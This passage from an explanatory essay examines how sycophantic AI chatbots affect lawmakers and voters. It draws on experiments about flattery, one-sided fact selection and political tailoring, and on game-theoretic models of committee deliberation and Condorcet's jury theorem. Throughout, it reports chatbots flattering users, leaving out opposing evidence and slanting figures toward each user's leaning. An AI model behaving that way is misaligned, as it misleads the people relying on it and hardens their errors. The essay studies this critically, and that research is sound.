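The gap tends to shrink because both members move toward the same signal. Only the flattery they did not expect counteracts this, and its effect on the gap is doubled because it pushes them in opposite directions. The next table gives the results when w is 0.5.

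| Push beyond what they expected | Ito's new estimate | Berg's new estimate | Gap (initially 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 1 |
| 0.5 (5 points) | 52.5% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 1 (10 points) | 55% | 35% | 2 |
| 2 (20 points) | 60% | 30% | 3 |

The last row shows the result when a sycophantic system reports the trial's 45 per cent as 65 to Ito and 25 to Berg, and neither suspects the change.

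Unexpected flattery drives the two further apart only when it exceeds half of their initial gap. The same push can therefore bring firm opponents closer together and widen a slight disagreement between two moderates. If Ito and Berg had started 5 points apart, an unexpected push of 5 points would have left them 7.5 points apart.

Even when users expect the right amount of flattery on average, they lose information if the amount varies. In the model, the weight they should give to the advice is

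w = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_a² + σ_β²),

where σ_u² is the variance of the user's prior, σ_a² is the noise in the adviser's signal and σ_β² is the variance of the flattery. If these are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, w is 0.5, and the advice cuts the user's uncertainty from 1 to 0.5. If the flattery never varied, w would be 0.67 and her uncertainty would fall to 0.33. A chatbot that always exaggerates by the same amount is more useful than an erratic one.

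Discounting the advice works here because the adviser's payoff depends on its message, not on the user's decision. Crawford and Sobel's adviser would exaggerate more to offset the discount. Conlon and Schwardmann's adviser behaves more like the language models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment.

### Opponents who moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each participant completed ten of 30 decision tasks, most of them for real money. The tasks included investing, estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. On some tasks, chosen at random, they then decided alone. On the others, they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot, and the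 opening message stated their leaning. In half of these chats, the researchers also instructed the chatbot to help the user feel confident about that leaning.

Even without the instruction, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The two sides' choices still moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot with instruction to flatter |
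|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that favoured the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gap between the two sides' confidence that the higher choice was right | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Change in average error, on tasks with a right answer | – | −0.12 | −0.10 |

(All rows except the first are in standard deviations.)

The ordinary chatbot removed about a fifth of the gap between choices. The more flattering one removed almost none of it, though it did not widen the gap compared with no chat. Its improvement in accuracy is also less certain, because it falls to 0.04 standard deviations after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

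The model gives a rough estimate of the extra flattery. If users fully expected the ordinary chatbot's slant, a fall of 0.22 from a gap of 1.03 means they gave its advice a weight of 0.21. With the same weight, the more flattering version must have added an unexpected push of about 0.44 standard deviations in each direction. A push above 0.51 would have widened the gap.

People who used the more flattering chatbot made roughly the same choices as they would have without advice, but it made each side surer of its position. A legislator who is surer of her view has less reason to read the opposing brief or ask for a second opinion.

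Most experts expected a different result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Eighty-two per cent predicted that it would make those choices diverge, and only 10 per cent predicted as much convergence as occurred. Most of those who predicted any convergence expected flattery to backfire by making users suspicious. If that were true, more flattery should have produced more convergence, but it produced less. Respondents answered questions about sycophancy just before making their forecasts, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers.

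Participants probably converged because of the information the chatbot gave them. They converged more in conversations where it gave more facts or more opposing arguments, but no more in longer conversations, which counts against the idea that they just used the time to think again. These are only correlations, since what a chatbot brings up depends partly on what the user types. But participants also became more accurate, which random confusion would not explain.

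There is weaker evidence that people expected the flattery and corrected for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the others. Regular users may know better how much chatbots flatter, which would fit the model. But they also found the chats much more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would increase convergence even if they didn't correct for flattery.

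The result is also less secure for the tasks that most resemble legislation. Eight of the 30 tasks had a moral or social side, including the inflation policy, redistributing prize money and deciding how much society should spend to cure a disease. Convergence on these eight was about 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.16 on the rest. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Both figures use participants' confidence in place of their choices for three yes-or-no tasks.

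### Surer of being right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reached a much more worrying conclusion about personal conflicts. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dilemma in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Some read an AI reply that took their side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

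In the imagined dilemmas, people who got the sycophantic reply felt 62 and 43 per cent more "in the right" and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. In the real conflicts, they felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Whether the reply was warm or neutral made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written it. The effects were stronger among people who considered the adviser objective.

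Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic adviser with a non-sycophantic one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic adviser with no adviser. In the wage-bill example, these comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose Ito and Berg both expect a push of 5 points. An adviser that flatters by that amount halves the gap between them, from 20 points to 10. An honest adviser reduces it to 5, because they still correct for flattery that isn't there. An experiment comparing the two advisers would find that flattery doubled the gap, while one comparing the flattering adviser with no adviser would find that the gap halved. Both findings would be correct, but only the first comparison isolates the effect of flattery.

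The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns actual choices. The results roughly agree where the measures were similar, since extra flattery also made people more confident in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

The topic probably matters too. People can learn how tax brackets work from a chatbot, but when they ask about a quarrel, they give it only one side and get few new facts back. A lawmaker could ask either kind of question. Ito might ask what share of jobs a wage subsidy usually creates, which the chatbot can answer from studies. But if she wrote the bill and asks whether her critics are being unfair, her question is much closer to the ones in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

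### Political views and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on politics. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Standard models had no effect, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of the same research. The harm therefore came from chatbots that flattered more than standard ones, and convergence in the 30 tasks also disappeared with that kind of chatbot.

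Rathje and colleagues also tested the effects of the chatbots' facts and friendliness separately. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, too, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted choices better than flattering language did. Removing the compliments from Ito's chatbot could therefore leave most of the problem in place.

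They also found that participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This weakens the theory that users correct for flattery, because people who see no bias have no reason to correct for it.

But Conlon and Schwardmann's main result can hold even if users don't correct for the slant. Suppose Ito believes 55 per cent of the jobs would be new, and a chatbot with a 5-point slant tells her 50. Even if she takes that figure at face value, she moves down to 52.5, because the figure is still less extreme than her original view. Users who trust the chatbot move apart only if its slanted figure is more extreme than their own, as it was when the chatbot told her 65. This would explain why ordinary chatbots can bring choices together and very sycophantic ones can harden political attitudes, whether or not anyone notices the slant.

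The results of these experiments also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' and Rathje and colleagues' experiments, but those in Conlon and Schwardmann's rated the more flattering version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. However, Rathje and colleagues' alternative was a chatbot that argued with the user, while Conlon and Schwardmann's was already fairly agreeable. People may like about as much flattery as they get now. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but the researchers found no trend toward more sycophancy since 2024.

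### True examples and long conversations

Ito can subtract a known exaggeration from a figure, but she cannot correct a list of true examples that way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this problem by asking people to discover a hidden rule from number sequences that fit it. A sycophantic AI picks sequences that also fit the user's current guess. All of them are genuine, so the user becomes more confident without getting closer to the rule. In the group that used a standard GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds. People who saw random examples of the true rule did better because some of those examples contradicted their guesses.

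The same thing could happen with evidence about the wage bill. Suppose Ito thinks it equally likely that such subsidies succeed in 80 per cent of regions or in only 50 per cent. If three trials chosen at random all succeeded, her belief in the higher figure should rise from 50 to 80 per cent, because that result has a probability of 0.51 if the higher figure is right and 0.13 if the lower one is. But if the chatbot went looking for three successes, it could have found them in either case, so she should not change her mind.

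Long conversations with a flattering chatbot can also make a user increasingly confident in something false. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a model by Chandra and colleagues in which a user suggests an idea, a sycophantic chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. The user in the model is vulnerable to this spiral despite updating beliefs perfectly on new evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such drift over their ten tasks, but each task was on a new subject and each chat lasted only a few minutes, whereas a lawmaker may discuss one bill with the same chatbot for weeks.

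### What happens when people discuss policy with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) judges chatbots' influence by whether it resembles that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens are surveyed, read balanced briefing materials, debate in small groups, question experts, and are then surveyed again. If chatbots change people's minds in the same directions as deliberative polls do, their influence is more likely to come from information and argument.

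Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a topic from earlier deliberative polls, and a control group discussed travel. The topics covered 65 proposals. About half were on tax, benefits, energy and voting, and the rest were on how chatbots should behave. About 44 per cent of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On the proposals about US policy, people's positions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

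Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. This suggests that ordinary chatbots give people some of the information they would get from a balanced debate. The test cannot show that the citizens in the original polls were right.

However, the chats did not reduce disagreement as the deliberative polls did. On US policy, the spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by 0.11 after the chats. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chats. The evidence that chatting about policy increased the spread is weak, because the difference from the travel group could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

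Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference. Another likely explanation is that people meet their opponents in a deliberative poll but not when they chat with an AI. Kroner Dale and colleagues also warn that a chatbot could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments.

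These results differ from the convergence in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. Measurement may explain part of the difference. A chat can bring the averages of two sides closer together while spreading out individuals within each side, which would leave the overall spread unchanged or larger. But that would not explain why the party gap did not shrink. New facts may change people's answers to political questions less than their answers on investments or taxes, or people may already have heard most of the political arguments.

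### A push in the same direction

A chatbot can also push every user the same way, whatever their politics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, randomly assigned American voters to get information about political issues by talking with a chatbot. The voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preference as the chatbot. People who followed the news, took an interest in politics or knew more about language models were no less susceptible.

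In the wage-bill model, shifting every member's estimate by the same amount leaves the gap between members unchanged. If the adviser adds an unexpected 10 points to the figure it gives both Ito and Berg, and each gives that figure a weight of 0.5, both estimates rise by 5 points. A test that measured only convergence would not detect this problem, even though the whole chamber had become too optimistic about the bill.

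The direction of such a push is hard to predict from a model's general politics. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 31 models how they would vote on bills from the 2023–24 Congress and compared the answers with the votes of 551 legislators. On the main dimension that separates the parties, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans. On a second dimension, related to civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86 per cent of congressional Democrats. In similar tests using voter survey questions, the same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another, so an adviser that looks balanced overall may still push hard on wage subsidies.

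The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch is more optimistic. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), he used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered people toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left, according to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*.

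This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiments. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) describes it as a simulation, so it shows which way the chatbots would push people with given views, but not whether real people would change their views. A harsher criticism in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

A chatbot can move toward the user's side and still nudge the user toward the centre, so Burn-Murdoch's finding is compatible with the evidence that models tailor their answers. Suppose a chatbot places itself at 5 on a ten-point scale when it knows nothing about the user, and at 7 when it talks to a conservative who stands at 9. It has tailored its answer by two points and is still more moderate than the user. A liberal at 1 might get an answer at 3. The chatbot would nudge both users toward the centre but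 give them different accounts of the same policy.

### How a lawmaker's position differs

None of these experiments used lawmakers, who have staff, party whips and sometimes years of experience with a subject, and so probably give less weight to any one chatbot. If Ito and Berg gave it a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, an expected amount of flattery would narrow the 20-point gap between them to 16 points instead of 10. An unexpected extra push of 20 points would widen the gap to 24 points instead of 30. Both the benefit and the harm would shrink in proportion, but flattery would start to widen the gap at the same point as before.

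This protection works only if the staff are a separate source. If an aide asks a chatbot about the bill and puts the answer in a briefing, Ito may read the same slanted evidence twice and treat the second reading as confirmation. She may also trust it more the second time, because she would correct for her aide's known opinions but not for a chatbot's flattery.

A specialist should give the advice even less weight, because she starts with less uncertainty. Suppose the adviser's signal and the variation in its flattery together have a variance of 1. A member whose uncertainty is also 1 should give the advice a weight of 0.5, but a labour market specialist whose uncertainty is 0.25 should give it 0.2. The specialist may also notice when a well-known study is missing. On bills outside her speciality, a member's general interest in politics may not help much, since it gave voters in Aldahoul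 and colleagues' experiment no detectable protection.

Lawmakers may find it harder than the participants did to anticipate flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the opening message stated the user's leaning, so users could see what information the chatbot had about them. Ito's chatbot might infer her politics from its memory of earlier conversations without her knowing. She could also misjudge the slant after switching to a new model, or from a general chatbot to one her party built, because she would still be correcting for the old system's slant.

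Party pressure makes votes less responsive to advice than the participants' choices were. A member who follows the whip will vote the same way whether she thinks 40 or 60 per cent of the jobs would be new. Even without a whip, a member's estimate can change a lot without changing her vote. In every row of the wage-bill table, Ito's estimate stays above her threshold of 30 per cent and Berg's stays below his threshold of 60 per cent, so she still votes yes and he still votes no. Advice probably has more influence when members have more freedom, such as when they draft amendments, question witnesses or decide which bills to sponsor.

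Party loyalty could also make flattery more effective. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on questions tied to people's identities, and mention politics as a possible example. A lawmaker has often defended her position in public before she asks a chatbot about it, and she may want arguments for the next debate more than a test of whether she is right. A one-sided answer would then suit her, and she would have little reason to correct for its slant.

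Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's power to persuade may be hard to turn into real-world influence. One obstacle is getting people's attention. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, but most voters have no such reason to discuss policy with one. That obstacle is smaller for lawmakers like Tuberville and King, who already ask chatbots about policy without being paid.

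## Whether members pass on in debate what their advisers tell them

Even good advice about the wage bill helps the chamber only if Ito bases her vote on it or shares it with her colleagues. Hers is one vote in 101 and will rarely decide the result, so most of the value of what she knows depends on her sharing it in debate. But her colleagues know that she wants a particular result.

### Three members with one clue each

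*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) models a committee that talks before it votes. Its example is a jury, but the model applies equally well to a subcommittee of three deciding on the wage bill. Suppose the bill is equally likely to work or fail, and everyone wants to pass it only if it works. Each member has one private clue from an adviser, which is right with probability p. The members differ only in how much evidence they require. Ito, who is keen, would pass the bill if at least one of the three clues were favourable, while Berg, who is cautious, would need all three to be.

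If members vote without talking, they waste information. Suppose Ito sits with two cautious members and the bill needs all three votes. If the other two vote according to their clues, her vote matters only when both have favourable clues and vote yes. Two favourable clues are enough evidence for her, so she votes yes even if her own clue is unfavourable. The bill then sometimes passes on two favourable clues, although the cautious members wanted three.

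Announcing the clues before the vote would solve this if everyone told the truth. Suppose, though, that the bill needs only a majority and everyone knows that Ito's two colleagues are cautious. Her announcement can change the result only if both of them have favourable clues, and then she wants the bill to pass. She therefore does best to announce a favourable clue whatever her adviser told her, so the others have no reason to believe her. Austen-Smith and Feddersen build on an earlier proof by Coughlan that if members are known to require different amounts of evidence, no voting rule can guarantee that they all tell the truth.

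### Why it helps not to know who is in the majority

Now suppose that members don't know each other's leanings, and that each colleague is cautious with probability q. Ito's clue is unfavourable and the committee decides by majority. A lie could change the result in two situations. If both colleagues are cautious and have favourable clues, they would pass a bill that she wants. If both are keen and have unfavourable clues, they would pass a bill that all three clues count against, which even she would regret. She tells the truth if the lie is at least as likely to backfire as to help her:

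(1 − q)² [p³ + (1 − p)³] ≥ q² p(1 − p).

The same condition applies in reverse to a cautious member with a favourable clue, so everyone is honest only if neither leaning is too common.

| Accuracy of each clue | Chance that a colleague is cautious, if all are to be honest |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48–52% |
| 75% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 26–74% |
| 99% | 9–91% |

In this model, a more accurate adviser makes the member it serves more truthful, because accurate clues tend to match. If Ito's clue is unfavourable, her colleagues' clues probably are too, which is when a lie can backfire. The bottom row overstates the benefit, though. When clues are 99 per cent accurate, two favourable clues and one unfavourable one make it 99 per cent likely that the bill works. Few real members would be cautious enough to reject it, so most would agree and have nothing to gain by lying.

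Party labels and voting records usually tell lawmakers more about each other's leanings than this argument assumes they know, so it applies best to bills that divide the parties internally. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making speakers declare their biases before they speak in a debate discourages them from sharing information, which is awkward for anyone who favours openness. If Ito told colleagues that her figures came from an assistant built for one faction of her party, the disclosure might have the same effect.

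Meirowitz (2007), in *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation*, shows that members will debate truthfully only if those of every type are optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. This condition is easier to meet in a small group. Suppose each colleague has a 45 per cent chance of being keen on a proposal. In a committee of three, a keen member has a 70 per cent chance of being in the majority, because she needs only one ally. In a chamber of 101, her chance is about 18 per cent. Members of a larger group may therefore have less reason to share what they know, even though the group has more information in total. Meirowitz finds many cases in which excluding some members at random would improve the decision.

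Secrecy about leanings doesn't benefit everyone. In *A Note on Preference Uncertainty and Communication in Committees* (2008), Austen-Smith and Feddersen reduce the committee to a speaker, who may be in the minority, and a decision maker, who stands for the majority. Each has a clue, and the clues agree with probability p. The speaker is honest if the chance that they share a leaning is at least 1 − p. With p at 0.75 and an even chance of a shared leaning, the decision maker always gets the decision she would want if she knew both clues, and the speaker gets his preferred decision 87.5 per cent of the time. If their leanings were public, each would get their preferred decision 93.75 per cent of the time, so secrecy helps the majority at the speaker's expense. If the chance of a shared leaning is only 20 per cent, the speaker reveals nothing unless he knows they share one, and both do better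 when their leanings are public.

A committee of three can't arrange this just by asking everyone to state their leanings first. Suppose two members lean one way and the third leans the other. If all three stated their leanings honestly, the third would know he was outnumbered and would stop sharing his clue. One of the other two can therefore gain by falsely claiming that she leans his way. He then thinks he is in the majority and shares his clue truthfully, and she votes with her real ally.

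### A veto makes exaggeration safe

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's main theorem shows that a unanimity rule can make members less honest in debate, though people often expect it to produce the most thorough discussion because everyone has to be persuaded. If a bill needs every vote, Ito can falsely announce a favourable clue without risk, because she can still vote no after hearing her colleagues' clues. Her lie matters only when she wants the bill and someone else needs convincing, so not knowing her colleagues' leanings no longer gives her a reason to be honest.

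A mathematical proof shows that under unanimity rule, all members can be fully honest only if everyone knows that they would always agree once they had shared their information. Members of such a committee could also be fully honest under any other voting rule. Few legislatures require unanimity, but a coalition government in which every party can block a bill has much the same problem.

The theorem assumes that all members agree on which direction a piece of evidence points, though they may differ about its strength. Austen-Smith and Feddersen acknowledge that people often see what they hope to see. AI advisers could make this worse if they described the same trial to Ito as a success and to Berg as a failure. The two could then report the trial honestly and still fail to inform each other.

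### Evidence that colleagues can check

The results so far assume that members can say anything. Mathis shows in *Deliberation with Evidence* (2011) that both conclusions reverse when members can prove what they know. Unanimity becomes the only rule that always supports full sharing, and under fairly general conditions uncertainty about members' preferences prevents it. *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information*, an earlier paper on the same question, gives certified documents and limits on lying or exaggeration as examples of proof.

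The subcommittee shows why the results reverse. If members can prove their clues, Ito can't pass off an unfavourable clue as a favourable one, but she can keep quiet. Colleagues who know she is keen will assume her silence hides bad news, so she gains nothing by it; if she were cautious, they would assume it hid good news. When they don't know her leaning, they can't tell which to assume, so some members can hide evidence successfully. Under unanimity rule, colleagues can treat every silence as bad news for the bill, so a keen member will show any favourable clue she has. A cautious member has no need to hide one, because she can block the bill anyway.

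This reasoning fails if a silent member may really have nothing to show. Ito could once have plausibly said that she hadn't had time to look into the bill. If her colleagues know she has a chatbot that can find studies in a minute, that excuse is weaker and her silence is more suspicious. AI advisers could help debate in this way, provided that members pass on the documents themselves. A chatbot's summary proves very little, and its citations may be invented, so a colleague would need to open the study.

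### When every member has a well-informed adviser

When members choose a quantity, such as the subsidy rate, their honesty also depends on how much the listener already knows. In *Strategic information transmission networks* (Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani, 2013), each clue is a yes with probability θ, as in Migrow and colleagues' model of political advisers, but the players inform one another. Each sets her own rate and cares about everyone else's, as national governments do when their policies affect their neighbours.

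If Berg holds n clues and l of them are yes, his best estimate of θ is (l + 1)/(n + 2). Changing one clue from no to yes therefore raises his estimate by 1/(n + 2). Suppose Ito's clue is a no and she wants a rate that is higher than Berg's by b. Like the expert who advises Migrow and colleagues' leader, she gains from a lie only if it moves the listener by less than 2b, so she is honest with Berg if

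b ≤ 1 / (2(n + 2)),

where n includes Berg's own clue, Ito's and any others that he believes.

| Clues Berg holds, including Ito's | How far one clue moves him (points) | Largest difference in aims at which Ito is honest (points) | Berg's typical miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12.5 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 12.9 |
| 18 | 5 | 2.5 | 9.1 |

Galeotti and colleagues' model has no AI in it, but applying it to a legislature full of private advisers suggests that what a member learns from an adviser can replace what colleagues would have told him. Suppose three colleagues each have one clue and each want a rate 8 points higher than Berg does. All three can be honest with him, because he then holds four clues, counting his own, and the limit is 8.3 points. If a chatbot gives him one more, the limit for five clues would be 7.1 points, so only two colleagues can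 remain honest and he again ends up with four clues. A chatbot that supplied three clues would displace all three colleagues and leave him as well informed as before, so he gains only from the fourth clue onward.

This chatbot is accurate and has no politics. Honest exchange becomes harder only because Berg knows more. If every member had such an adviser, honest exchange would become harder for all of them.

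A very well-informed adviser would more than make up for the loss. If the chatbot gave Berg seven clues and his colleagues told him nothing, his typical miss would still fall from 16.7 points to 12.9. But the formula treats all clues as interchangeable, and a colleague may know something that no chatbot does, such as how employers in her district used the last subsidy. Galeotti and colleagues note that an extra clue need not lose influence in this way when clues concern different aspects of a question, so lawmakers may stay honest about local knowledge longer than the formula implies.

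Speaking in public changes a member's incentive to lie, because one statement moves several listeners at once. Suppose Berg wants a rate 20 points lower than Ito does, and a third member, Lund, wants one 48 points higher. Each has one clue, and Ito could not be honest with either of them in private. In public, she would like to hide a yes to bring Lund's rate down, but that would also lower Berg's, which she already thinks is too low. With these numbers, she still gains by lying. If Lund gets one more clue from somebody else, Ito's statement moves him less. The harm from misleading Berg then outweighs the gain from misleading Lund, so she tells the truth. A better-informed listener can therefore make public debate more honest, which is the opposite of what happens in private.

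The private effect matters most in small groups. Galeotti and colleagues analyse two camps whose members share everything within their own camp. In a chamber of 101, members would privately share all their clues with the other camp only if the camps' aims differed by less than half a percentage point. Parties are usually much further apart, so AI advisers could do little to reduce private honesty between them. They could reduce it more in a working group of four or five members with fairly similar aims.

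### How honest people are in experiments

People tell the truth in committees much more often than these models predict. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) varied both the voting rule and how far members' interests conflicted. Without discussion, different rules produced clearly different outcomes, as theory predicts. Discussion shrank those differences and made decisions more efficient under every rule, including unanimity. Participants mostly reported their clues truthfully and then voted for the option that most reports favored.

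Those participants could chat freely and didn't know each other's preferences, both of which might encourage honesty. Le Quement and Marcin (2017), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, removed both conditions. They put 384 students in Bonn into committees of three, gave them clues that were right 70 per cent of the time, and paid them according to the group's decision. In some committees, everyone knew that one member's payoffs favoured a different option from the other two's. When these members drew a clue that went against their own side, they misreported it only 21.9 per cent of the time, although theory predicts that they will say nothing informative. The figure was 14.9 per cent for the other two members and 10.2 per cent in committees where all three had the same payoffs.

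The average combines two groups. Le Quement and Marcin classified 82 per cent of participants as consistently truthful and 18 per cent as consistently lying when a clue went against their side. The liars were also better at voting in their own financial interest. Professional politicians may well resemble the liars more than the average student does. Lying also increased slightly as participants gained experience.

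Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, also found that committees of three made better decisions than theory predicts, under both majority and unanimity rule. Their participants correctly expected others to be mostly truthful but gave too much weight to the latest information they had received. Breitmoser and Valasek suggest that this overreaction explains the honesty, because someone who overrates her own clue thinks her colleagues would be right to follow it and so sees less reason to misreport it. Adding the overreaction to a standard model raised the share of behaviour it could explain from about 40 to 87 per cent.

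Groups also fail to share information when nobody has a reason to hide it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Every member knew some facts that the others didn't, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. All three members earned a bonus if they unanimously chose the right candidate. Only 32.6 per cent of the groups did so unaided, partly because people in such tasks tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

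In other groups, an AI system summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. It wasn't told which candidate was best. The success rate rose to 56.5 per cent, whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. But only the shared version significantly increased the number of privately held facts that members revealed about the best candidate. Unaided groups revealed an average of 1.7, groups with private assistants 1.9 and groups with a shared assistant 2.3. The difference between the two AI versions could be due to chance. The private assistants also helped in some other way, perhaps by reducing repetition of facts that everyone had.

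These assistants managed a discussion and gave no advice about the candidates. Another experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), instructed its AI not to argue for or against the policy and not to praise or criticise the participant's stance. Researchers have tested how honest people are when interests conflict, and how neutral AI help works in groups. No published experiment appears to have given members with conflicting aims private AI advice and then let them decide what to tell each other, so the displacement of Berg's colleagues remains a prediction. There also appears to be no published experiment with partisan advisers.

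### What tuning adds

A politically tuned adviser changes which evidence a member brings to the debate and how much she trusts it. Sycophantic advisers might tell Ito only about the study that found 45 per cent of the jobs were new, and Berg only about the one that found 20 per cent.

Debate can make up for what advisers leave out surprisingly well. Berg wants the bill to fail, so he has a strong reason to bring up the study that Ito's adviser omitted, and she can check that it exists. Ito wants the bill to pass, so she has just as strong a reason to bring up the study that supports it. Both studies get raised even if each member is thoroughly partisan, provided that both sides take part in the debate and someone listens.

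Ito may not listen closely, because extra flattery tends to make people surer of their views, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Galeotti and colleagues' formula suggests that her overconfidence could also make Berg less honest with her. Suppose Ito has one clue of her own and two from her adviser, and Berg has one to report. If she weighs all four correctly, he is honest as long as their aims differ by no more than 8.3 points. If she counts each of her adviser's clues twice, his report moves her less and the limit falls to 6.3 points.

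Overconfidence could have the opposite effect on what Ito says herself. If Breitmoser and Valasek are right, a member who overrates her evidence will be more willing to share it. The committee would then hear sincere reports of one-sided evidence, and it wouldn't find the problem by looking for signs of dishonesty.

Tuning would also make members less likely to admit evidence against their own side. When a known supporter of the bill reports that a trial went badly, colleagues have good reason to believe her. Le Quement and Marcin found that when a report went against the majority's leaning, majority members gave it slightly more weight if it came from the lone minority member than if it came from their own side. In their experiment, though, such a report favoured the minority member's side, so it was not an admission. Ito can admit that a trial went badly only if her adviser has told her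 about it.

The danger is greatest in meetings where everyone leans the same way, such as a party group settling its position before the debate. In Fu and colleagues' tests, models with information on both a user's politics and her opinion left out one side's facts or arguments in 39 per cent of comments. If the advisers of three like-minded members each left out a study that contradicted their view that often, independently of one another, there would be a 6 per cent chance that none of the three had heard of it. If the advisers all left it out in the same cases, the chance would be 39 per cent, and nobody at the meeting would have any reason to look for it.

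## How common and party-tuned advisers affect a majority vote

A chamber's majority vote can be far more accurate than its individual members, because when members make different mistakes, most of the mistakes cancel out. An AI adviser can make every member more accurate and still weaken this effect, because it leads many of them to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's theorem in a chamber of 101

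The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. According to Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, the theorem assumes that every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that members judge independently, with no influence from each other or from any outside source. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

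Suppose the wage bill either works or fails, all 101 members want it only if it works, and each independently judges correctly 60 per cent of the time. On average, 60.6 members vote correctly, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the chamber is right about 98 per cent of the time.

In the next table, every member and every adviser stays at 60 per cent, and only who listens to whom changes. The advisers are independent of one another.

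| How members decide | Correct majority |
|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 98% |
| All follow one adviser | 60% |
| Parties of 51 and 50 each follow their own adviser | 60% |
| Parties of 50 and 50 do so, and one member judges alone | 65% |
| Five groups of about 20 each follow their own adviser | 68% |
| Parties of 46 and 45 follow their advisers, and ten members judge alone | 71% |

A second adviser does not change the outcome when one party has 51 disciplined votes, because that party wins whatever the other party's adviser recommends. If one member breaks away, she decides every vote on which the two advisers disagree. Five advisers improve accuracy only a little, because the chamber is then as accurate as a five-person jury, however many members it has.

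No real legislature starts at 98 per cent accuracy, because members already take their positions from whips, party researchers and the same few newspapers. A chamber without AI probably resembles the lower rows of the table. A shared adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time would improve on any of those rows, but it would make a chamber of independent members much less accurate.

### How few followers it takes

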